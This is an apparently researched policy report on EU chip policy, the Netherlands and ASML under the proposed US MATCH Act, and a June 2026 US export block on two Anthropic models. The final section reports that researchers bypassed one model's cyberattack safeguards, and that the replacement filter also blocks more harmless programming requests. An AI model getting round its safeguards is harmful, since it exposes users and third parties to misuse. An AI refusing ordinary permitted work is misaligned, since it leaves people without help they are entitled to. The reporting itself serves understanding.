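The Commission proposed the first Chips Act in February 2022, eight months before the first broad US controls on AI chips. The act took effect in September 2023 and aimed to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The Commission expected it to attract about €43 billion in public and private investment, mostly from national governments and companies. The act made it easier for governments to subsidise kinds of factories that Europe did not yet have. By mid-2026 companies and governments had committed over €52 billion to such factories.

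In April 2025 the EU's auditors concluded that the 20% target was out of reach. Evertiq's *Europe's semiconductor target appears out of reach* (2025) reports that Europe's share was 9.8% in 2022 and would rise to only 11.7% by 2030, a forecast that Agence Europe's *EU will not be able to produce 20% of world semiconductors* attributes to the Commission. Annemie Turtelboom, who led the audit, said Europe would have to roughly quadruple its capacity to reach 20% (van Gerven, 2025, *EU Chips Act “needs a reality check,” say auditors*). The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s strategy for microchips* (2025) adds that the Commission has limited powers and money of its own, so success depended on governments and companies it does not control.

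Even 11.7% may now be too optimistic. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) cites industry forecasts that world chip sales will rise from $796 billion in 2025 to $1.51 trillion in 2026, mainly because of AI processors and the memory they use. Europe makes very little of either, so its share could fall even as its factories expand.

The share is also a poor measure of independence, because the Commission counts the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU at every stage of the industry, including equipment. The figure therefore includes ASML's sales of machines, which mostly go to Asia, and probably leaves out the factory TSMC is building in Dresden.

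| Project | Planned cost | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, Dresden | Over €10 billion | Chips for cars and industry, 28 to 12 nm | Under construction, production planned for late 2027 |
| Infineon, Dresden | €5 billion | Power and analogue chips | Built, with production planned from 2026 |
| STMicroelectronics, Catania | €5 billion | Silicon carbide power chips | Full capacity planned for 2033 |
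| Intel, Magdeburg | €30 billion | Advanced processors | Cancelled in July 2025 |
| GlobalFoundries and STMicroelectronics, Crolles | €7.5 billion | Low-power chips, down to 18 nm | Stalled |
| Wolfspeed and ZF, Saarland | About €3 billion | Silicon carbide power chips | Abandoned |

Intel's factory in Magdeburg was the only one of these that could have made processors as advanced as Nvidia's. Germany had offered almost €10 billion towards it, but Intel was losing money and had too few customers to fill a new plant. Intel, an American company, also owns the EU's most advanced working factory, in Leixlip, Ireland. The surviving projects should protect carmakers from another shortage like that of 2021, but they won't help data centres that cannot get Nvidia processors.

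### Chips Act 2.0

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the first act. According to European Parliament Research, the first act concentrated on building large factories and neglected advanced design, packaging, materials and demand from European industry. The new act would use public purchasing to give European chips their first customers. Its most ambitious project is a factory combining the most advanced manufacturing with the packaging that AI processors need, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033 and volume production later.

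The proposal has no budget yet, because governments are still negotiating the EU's spending for 2028 to 2034 (Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes*). The European Parliament's industry committee is considering the proposal, which national governments must also approve. Intel's plans for Magdeburg suggest that a single leading-edge factory would cost about €30 billion. A European factory would also need enough buyers to keep it busy, and nearly all the large designers of AI chips are American companies that already use TSMC.

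### European processors

Designing a chip is much cheaper than making it, and Europe has designed working products. SiPearl, a French company, grew out of an EU programme begun in 2018 to put European processors in European supercomputers. Its first chip, Rhea1, has 80 cores based on designs from the British company Arm. SiPearl had hoped to deliver it several years earlier, but announced in July 2025 that it had sent the finished design to TSMC and expected samples in early 2026.

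Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor and does not compete with Nvidia's GPUs. Europe's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, is due to use Rhea1 in a smaller section for ordinary scientific programs, but it gets nearly all its AI computing power from about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

Axelera, in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, does design AI chips, though for running finished models rather than training new ones.

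| Chip | Main use | Speed, in trillions of 8-bit operations a second | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelera Metis | Image recognition in cameras and machines | 214 | On sale |
| Axelera Europa | Small and medium-sized models | 629 | Planned for the first half of 2026 |
| Axelera Titania | Running models in data centres | Not announced | In development, with public funding until 2028 |
| Nvidia H100 | Training and running large models | 1,979 | Since 2022 |

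Europa is efficient, with about a third of the H100's speed at only 45 watts. But it reads its memory at 200 gigabytes a second, against 8,000 for Nvidia's B300, so it would generate text slowly with a large language model. It could serve a factory or hospital that runs smaller models on its own premises.

Titania is part of DARE, a project that 38 European organisations launched in March 2025 with a budget of €240 million. DARE is developing three processors, one each for AI, scientific computing and general use. All three use RISC-V, the open instruction set that India's SHAKTI and VEGA also use. The budget is only slightly larger than that of India's planned GPU, and it must cover all three chips.

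TSMC makes both Rhea1 and Metis. Its Dresden factory will offer processes of the same generation as Metis, so Axelera might be able to have a similar chip made in Germany, but not one that matches Nvidia's. All these designers depend on foreign design software. Siemens, a German company, owns the third-largest supplier after Cadence and Synopsys, but that business is based in Oregon. When Washington restricted sales of design software to China for several weeks in 2025, Siemens had to comply along with its American rivals. A European processor would therefore be no safer than an Indian one from a cut-off that Taiwan supported.

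### Seven AI gigafactories

The EU's largest AI project is a group of data centres called "gigafactories". On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven of them, at a total cost of about €30 billion. Together they would more than double the EU's AI computing power (Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*).

EuroHPC, the EU body that buys supercomputers, set out preliminary conditions in June. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) describes four medium sites and three large ones, each built in two phases.

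| | Medium site | Large site | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum in phase one, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum in phase two, in H100 equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money in phase one | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Further EU money in phase two | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

National governments would match the EU's €5 billion, and private investors would supply the other €20 billion. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm. The rest depends on the next EU budget, and the public contribution is a promise to buy computing time rather than a construction grant (Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026)). Bidders therefore have to raise most of the money before they know whether the second phase will go ahead.

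The timetable is already slipping. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives 3 December as the deadline for the large sites. In early November EuroHPC extended the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give all governments time to approve their share of the money. The Commission wanted the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Winners have up to 18 months from signing to open the first phase, so the medium sites at least could easily miss the mid-2028 target.

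On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave the Commission a plan for the EU to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030 (Cuomo, *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030*, 2026). A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same share in September (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, 2026). Snabe's plan is not binding (The News International, *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race*, 2026).

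The gigafactories would hardly bring Europe closer to that goal. Their 600,000 H100 equivalents are less than 3% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship in 2026. Private companies would have to build nearly all the rest, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the most money to do so. If the target counts data centres by location, Europe could reach it while becoming more dependent on American cloud companies.

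### American chips in European buildings

Most gigafactory chips will almost certainly be American. AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm have signed letters of intent with the Commission to give bidders access to their hardware, as a follow-up to the 2025 trade deal (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026)). In that deal, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and align its technology security rules with those of the United States (European Commission's *Joint statement* (2025)). The intended purchases are worth more than the whole gigafactory programme, which would cost about $34 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate.

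The EU wants the sites to use European hardware, but its conditions give bidders little reason to choose it. EuroHPC JU only encourages bidders to consider European chips where these are competitive, mainly in the second phase. Part of each bid's score depends on the price of its computing time, adjusted for chip speed. A processor that is new, unproven and made in small numbers will usually score worse on this measure, although bidders can also earn points for contributing to technological sovereignty.

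Two of the conditions are hard to reconcile. The operator must keep the site immune from interference under foreign law, but if it buys American processors, it must take whatever measures are needed to comply with American restrictions on their use. Operators may not move the processors elsewhere without permission, and users must come from "like-minded" countries. The promised immunity therefore covers data and day-to-day management, but not future chip supplies.

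CEPA, an American think tank, had argued in *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* that the trade deal's security rules could bring back the Diffusion Rule's tiers in another form, with access depending on whether Washington trusted each site. The gigafactory conditions fit the prediction about sites, but the EU agreed to them itself, and nobody has yet refused chips to a European operator.

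Owning the data centre still reduces the risk of a sudden loss of computing power. The EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, and the Commission warned in a June report that relying on them endangered continuity of service as well as data (McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). If Washington ordered an American cloud company to drop a European customer, the customer could lose its computing power the same day. A European operator that owns its processors would keep them running, and would be affected later, when it needed spare parts, software updates or a newer generation.

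The protection is therefore temporary, lasting perhaps a few years for an operator that has all its chips. A gigafactory would be protected for less time. If every site were built to its minimum size, 63% of the computing power would arrive in the second phase, so if chip supplies were cut off after the first, Europe would have little more than a third of the planned capacity. Large American cloud companies may also rent space as "anchor customers" and run their share independently. That would help pay for the sites, but part of the computing power would remain under American control.

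### A European technology stack or managed dependence

Some Europeans want to replace foreign suppliers at every layer of digital technology, from chips and cloud services to software and models. Their best-known plan, the EuroStack report that the Bertelsmann Foundation published in 2025, called for about €300 billion over ten years. A study for the Chamber of Progress, an American group funded by technology companies, put the cost at more than ten times that. Both organisations had an interest in their answer, but much of the gap arises because EuroStack would pay for some European alternatives in each layer, while the Chamber of Progress study estimated the cost of replacing everything Europeans now buy from American companies.

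European AI companies are asking for something more limited. *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (March 2026), a letter from the European AI Forum on behalf of over 3,000 of them, backed the gigafactories as a way to avoid relying solely on foreign providers. These companies would gain from cheap local computing and from rules that kept larger American competitors out.

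The other camp accepts dependence on American chips and tries to make a cut-off unlikely or bearable through contracts, several suppliers and Europe's bargaining power. Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs* (2026) calls the promised $40 billion of chip purchases a boon for European AI and urges the Commission to take them seriously. It also concedes that nobody is obliged to spend the money and that American export rules mean supply is not guaranteed. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, has defended US technology against the push to replace it, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026).

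The case for managed dependence is strongest for chips used to train the largest models. Europe cannot make these chips before the 2030s, and a company forced to use weaker ones would fall behind immediately to guard against US restrictions that may never come. The case is weaker for cloud services and for running smaller models, where European products already exist and mainly lack customers.

Europe also has fewer ways to hedge than the theory suggests. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the cheapest protection is usually a second foreign supplier. For AI chips that would mean Huawei, but the gigafactory rules allow hardware only from Europe and like-minded countries. The EU can therefore reduce American leverage over its chip supply only by building alternatives at home. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, though, Reiners (2026) argues that the EU benefits when Chinese AI models compete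 with closed American ones, and that Europeans do not share Washington's wish to hold back Chinese AI.

Europe's bargaining power probably lies in ASML rather than in anything the Chips Act has paid for. Washington depends on Dutch cooperation to keep ASML's best machines out of China, and a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the company to cut its sales to China further.

### America, China or industrial decline

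The Commission attributes the first Chips Act to pandemic shortages and other countries' subsidies. It was not a response to American chip controls, which did not yet exist. The programme behind SiPearl is older than the act. European industry had also been losing ground for years, which was the central theme of an influential report that the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi made to the Commission in September 2024.

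The European Commission's case for Chips Act 2.0 explicitly cites attempts to coerce the EU and the "weaponisation" of supply chains. It names one example, Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple chips. After the Dutch government took control of the company in autumn 2025, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant and European carmakers ran short of parts. The United States also had a role, having blacklisted Nexperia's parent company. But the shortage came from China, and it involved the kind of cheap chips that Europe's new subsidies mostly support.

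Fear of the United States is clearer in policy on cloud services and data centres, where Europe's dominant suppliers are American. The International Criminal Court in The Hague, which is not an EU institution, made the clearest change of supplier. In February 2025 Washington sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, who then lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. That October the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

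Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the gigafactories in February 2025, four weeks after the Diffusion Rule had capped chip exports to most EU members. The announcement may have been a reaction to the rule, but it may also have been a reaction to OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project, announced in the same few weeks, or to DeepSeek's release of R1 in that period. Both made European ministers worry about falling behind. The June 2026 block on foreign access to Anthropic's models came too late to be a cause, as the regulation enabling the gigafactories had been in force since January.

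The EU has not yet reduced American leverage over its supply of AI chips. In 2025 it promised to buy more American AI chips and to align its security rules with Washington's, as part of a tariff deal like Malaysia's. Worries about American suppliers influenced the plans for AI gigafactories more than those for chip factories, but the gigafactories will mostly run on American processors. Europe can build a data centre in 18 months, but its first factory for advanced AI chips has no budget and may not begin pilot production until 2033.

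## The Netherlands and ASML: an ally that controls a chokepoint of its own

While most of the EU's chip projects aim to build an industry it lacks, the Netherlands already has one that everyone else depends on. Every leading AI processor, including Nvidia's, comes from a factory that uses ASML's machines. American officials have pressed Dutch governments since 2018 to keep these machines out of China, and Congress may soon pass a law to force the Dutch to do more. The dispute is a good test of Farrell and Newman's view that a dominant state loses leverage fastest when its allies defect.

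### What ASML makes, and how much of it is American

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and pass it through a film of water to sharpen the image, so engineers call them immersion machines. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which a laser produces by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Lenses would absorb this light, so extremely smooth mirrors direct it to the wafer.

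ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, though Nikon of Japan also sells immersion machines. A rival would also have to match ASML's suppliers, including the German companies Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers.

The older immersion machines also matter for AI, because SMIC uses them to print Huawei's processors. They need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing could reduce China's output of AI chips, even though ASML sold many of the machines legally years ago.

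American government laboratories did much of the early research on EUV, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources. But American parts did not make up enough of an EUV machine's value for Washington to block a sale to China on its own. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the US Commerce Department had examined this option, which required an American share of more than 25%. Washington had to persuade the Dutch government instead.

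### How Washington secured Dutch export limits

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale for months and, according to Reuters, gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on the risks when he visited the White House in July 2019. The Dutch government did not renew the licence. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

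In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the Biden administration to restrict more chipmaking tools. That September the Dutch government began requiring licences to export ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines. A month later the United States claimed authority over exports of two older models to advanced Chinese factories, no matter how little American content the machines had. The claim did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. In September 2024 the Netherlands added both models to its own export control list, so ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government for permission to export them.

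The Dutch government kept formal control over the decision by adopting the restriction Washington wanted. It cited its own security concerns, which were probably genuine, so American pressure may not be the only reason it adopted the restriction.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would apply similar pressure to every ally that makes important chipmaking tools, and set a deadline. American officials would list the equipment that China cannot yet make well in large numbers. Allies would then have to stop selling that equipment anywhere in China, except to existing foreign-owned factories. They would also have to restrict nearly all tools and parts for Chinese toolmakers and for Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

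The table compares the bill as introduced, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with the text its sponsor offered in committee three weeks later, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Introduced on 2 April 2026 | Committee text of 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
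| New sales of restricted tools | Refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| Servicing at restricted factories | Refusal | Licence required |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The change on servicing may matter less than it seems. The committee text's main clause on servicing sets no standard for judging applications, but another clause requires officials to certify every year that they judge servicing applications by the same standard as export applications, which is a presumption of denial. "Servicing" covers repairs, remote software updates, training and technical advice.

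If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on that country's companies itself. It could claim authority over machines with any controlled American content, or with a chip presumed to have been designed or made using American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip, so ASML would lose the protection that the 25% threshold gave it in 2018. Commerce could also stop American suppliers from providing parts for machines bound for China. It could lift the controls once the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the ally weakened its rules.

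Reiners points out that the White House could still decide how strictly to apply the law. President Trump might use that discretion to protect relations with Beijing, but ASML would then depend on the priorities of each new administration.

### How close the bill is to becoming law

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill nine days earlier. By July its supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from the Office of Senator Banks.

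The House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version because of the war with Iran (Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until the Megaspeed scandal strengthened its supporters in November.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Faisal reports that the negotiated version gives allies 150 days and requires American permission for servicing instead of banning it. As of 4 December the leaders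 had not released the combined defence bill, which both chambers must still pass and the president must sign.

### What ASML could lose, and the case for making it

ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, down from nearly a third in 2025. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. If China provides a fifth of revenue, that is probably close to everything ASML sells there. The actual loss should be smaller because ASML could still supply foreign-owned factories in China and sell some simpler machines to Chinese companies that make ordinary chips.

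Supporters of the bill argue that unequal controls leave gaps and punish American companies for obeying. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the largest American toolmakers, have to turn away some Chinese customers that Dutch and Japanese companies can still serve. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT* makes this argument, but it also claims that the allies have no matching restrictions, which ignores how far the Netherlands has tightened its rules since 2023. NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* cites a congressional report's finding that China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, or 39% of the main suppliers' revenue.

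The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, answers that European controls work and that there is "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). Both sides could be right, because leakage means that restricted machines reach China illegally, whereas Congress mainly objects to machines that Dutch rules allow ASML to sell. Bonnet and colleagues found that European and Japanese tool exports rose, which supports the American complaint.

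ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but Chinese chipmakers did begin helping local suppliers more once American controls cut them off. The effect probably differs between products, because China has a better chance of replacing the older machines, which the bill would newly restrict, than of copying EUV.

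Washington has also weakened its case by allowing Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China. Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, notes that the H200 cannot be made without the EUV machines that the Netherlands gave up selling to China. Washington let an American company earn money from a market it had asked a Dutch company to leave.

### European protest and the anti-coercion law

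By late June, Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). They objected more strongly as the bill came closer to passing.

- On 18 November Stanciuc reported that the Dutch foreign ministry had called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners".
- On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, who joined by video (Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico).
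- On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten stood beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris and criticised the plan (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026)).
- The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)).
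- By 5 December Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)).

Unlike Europe's chip subsidies, this reaction has only one plausible cause, because the governments are objecting to a specific American bill. But so far they have only protested. No European government has loosened an export limit, withheld anything from the United States or told ASML to ignore American rules. Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but offered closer coordination. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) similarly reports that the EU shares Washington's security aims.

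The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, applies when another country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The MATCH Act seems to fit, since it would impose controls on Dutch exports unless the Netherlands adopts particular rules. The EU could respond with tariffs, export restrictions, or limits on American companies' access to public contracts and services markets.

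Using the law could take longer than the 150 days that allies would have to comply. The European Commission normally has up to four months to investigate, and national governments then have about two months to decide whether coercion has taken place. That decision requires the support of 15 of the 27 members, representing 65% of the EU's population. The Netherlands and its five declared supporters together have about 45% of the population.

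The Hague Insider reported on 1 December that Brussels was considering retaliation, but the Commission is not known to have opened a case. Opening one would be the EU's first action that could harm US interests.

### Nexperia and pressure from both sides

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, has already been affected by conflicting American and Chinese rules. More than 70% of its chips, which go into parts such as car lights and airbags, pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging.

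The United States blacklisted Nexperia's parent company, Wingtech, in December 2024. The restrictions did not cover Nexperia itself until late September 2025, when an American ownership rule extended them to such subsidiaries. The Dutch government almost immediately used a Cold War emergency law to take control of Nexperia's main decisions. In early October a Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator.

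China then banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. By late October, Volkswagen and Volvo had warned that they might have to close factories. China began to allow some chip exports after the truce between Trump and Xi, which suspended the ownership rule. The Dutch government later gave up its control of the company as a gesture of goodwill, but Tan reports that carmakers had no workable solution until January 2026.

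Washington's role in causing the Dutch intervention is disputed. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure and said it feared that Europe would lose important technology through poor management. But court documents show that Dutch officials had told Nexperia it might get an American exemption if it replaced Zhang. This is good evidence that the American rule influenced the decision, though the officials may also have feared losing the technology.

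The costs fell mostly on Europe. Washington changed a rule aimed at Chinese ownership, and China retaliated against European carmakers. Washington and Beijing reached the truce that eased the shortage, with little Dutch involvement.

ASML could face a similar conflict. If it stops servicing machines at SMIC, it may break contracts with Chinese customers, and Reiners expects Beijing to punish the Netherlands to deter other American allies. If it continues, it could lose access to American parts and face penalties in the United States. Tan concludes that allies who are repeatedly harmed by American decisions they weren't consulted on will eventually stop cooperating. That is a forecast, but after Nexperia the Dutch government backed down to China and still kept its controls on ASML.

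### South Korea's memory makers

South Korean companies are exposed in a different way, because they run factories in China that need American tools. SK Hynix, the memory maker, planned to increase output at its factory in Dalian, China, to help pay for a potential $45 billion investment in New York. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department was reluctant to let it install the necessary American equipment. China's state-run Global Times urged South Korean companies to resist. They have some bargaining power, since American AI companies need their memory and Washington wants their factories. But so far they have asked for exemptions and tested Chinese tools as a precaution, without refusing to comply.

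### Is allied defection the main danger?

The Netherlands could do more damage to American leverage than any of the buyers discussed so far. No American company makes EUV machines, so if the Dutch left the coalition, the coalition's direct share of that market would fall from 100% to zero. An Indian processor or a Malaysian order for Huawei chips would weaken American leverage over one customer, whereas Dutch sales of EUV machines to China could eventually help Huawei supply many customers.

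American parts in ASML's machines make this much less likely. Even if the Dutch government allowed such a sale, Washington could withhold the light source or parts for it. ASML could try to redesign its machines without American technology, as Alcatel did with its satellites in about six years. But it would have to replace almost every chip in the machine and a light source that took decades to develop. It would also risk its business with American chipmakers such as Intel and Micron.

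Political defiance would be quicker, but the precedents conflict. Washington gave way when European governments defied it over the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, but European companies left Iran in 2018 against their governments' wishes. ASML depends on American suppliers and customers, so it looks more like the companies that left Iran. Its strongest protection is that American plans for advanced chip factories depend on its machines, so a complete break would hurt both countries.

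Defection by an ally is therefore probably the largest danger to American leverage over chips, but not the most likely one. Since 2019, the Dutch government has complained, negotiated and then tightened its controls. A more plausible risk is that it will cooperate less willingly, for example by approving more sales under its own rules or refusing the next American request. Tan's argument about uneven sacrifices applies best here, because the Netherlands can resist in these ways without risking a break with Washington.

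If the bill passes, a Dutch order for ASML to service a machine at SMIC would be a clearer sign of defection than a licence to do so. Such an order would resemble the instructions European governments gave their companies in 1982. A licence alone would not be enough, because ASML could hold one and still refuse the work to comply with American law.

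## The June 2026 block on foreign access to Anthropic's models

The US government can cut off foreign access to an American AI model by writing to the company that runs it, whereas it needs Dutch help to keep lithography machines out of China. In June 2026, it wrote to Anthropic and required a licence for any foreigner to use the company's two newest models. Both models went offline the same evening for every customer, including those in the United States and allied countries. The government withdrew the controls 18 days later.

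### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

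Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its older models online.

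On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept Fable 5 blocked and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

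Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5, the stronger cybersecurity tool, while Anthropic discussed access for foreign partners with the government. Allies were therefore still waiting for Mythos 5 after the formal controls had ended.

Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised government testers early access to future models that matter for national security, prompt warnings about serious safeguard failures, and computing power for government research. Washington had not asked foreign governments for anything, so they made no concessions.

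### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never used the interim-controls power, according to an expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

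Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that only access to the model's abilities crosses the border. When someone in London asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights do not move to London. The Commerce Department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that remote use of software was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that authority. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered the weights of some models, but not their use.

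The government's best reply relies on the existing rule on deemed exports, which treats sharing controlled technical information with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Code that a model writes for breaking into a network might count as such information. Mayer Brown considers a similar reading, in which the department was worried about what these two models could produce and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. But the letter doesn't identify the controlled goods or technology the information would relate to.

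An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls soon afterwards, which left the legal question open.

Whether the June order was lawful matters for the theory of weaponized interdependence. If it was, foreign users of AI models lack the legal protection against a cut-off that Farrell and Newman found in the case of the internet. The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres did not need the power used in June, because it controls the supply of chips to the data centre.

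### The stated danger and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. That risk could justify a worldwide rule, since a Chinese agency could open an account through a company in a friendly country. But it doesn't explain why the department made no quick exception for allied governments.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws that were already known. The company later reported that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could use a Chinese model to get most of what the block withheld.

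Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. A bypass was also found within three days of release, so officials could reasonably worry that worse ones would follow. Anthropic expects somebody to find a much broader one eventually. The administration says the company did not take the warning seriously.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had and whether it had tested rival models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that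 companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the June order. But a foreign customer could reasonably conclude that a dispute between an American company and its government might cut them off from a service they relied on.

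### Why cutting off a model differs from cutting off chips

| | Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre | Fable 5 used over the internet | An open model on the user's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
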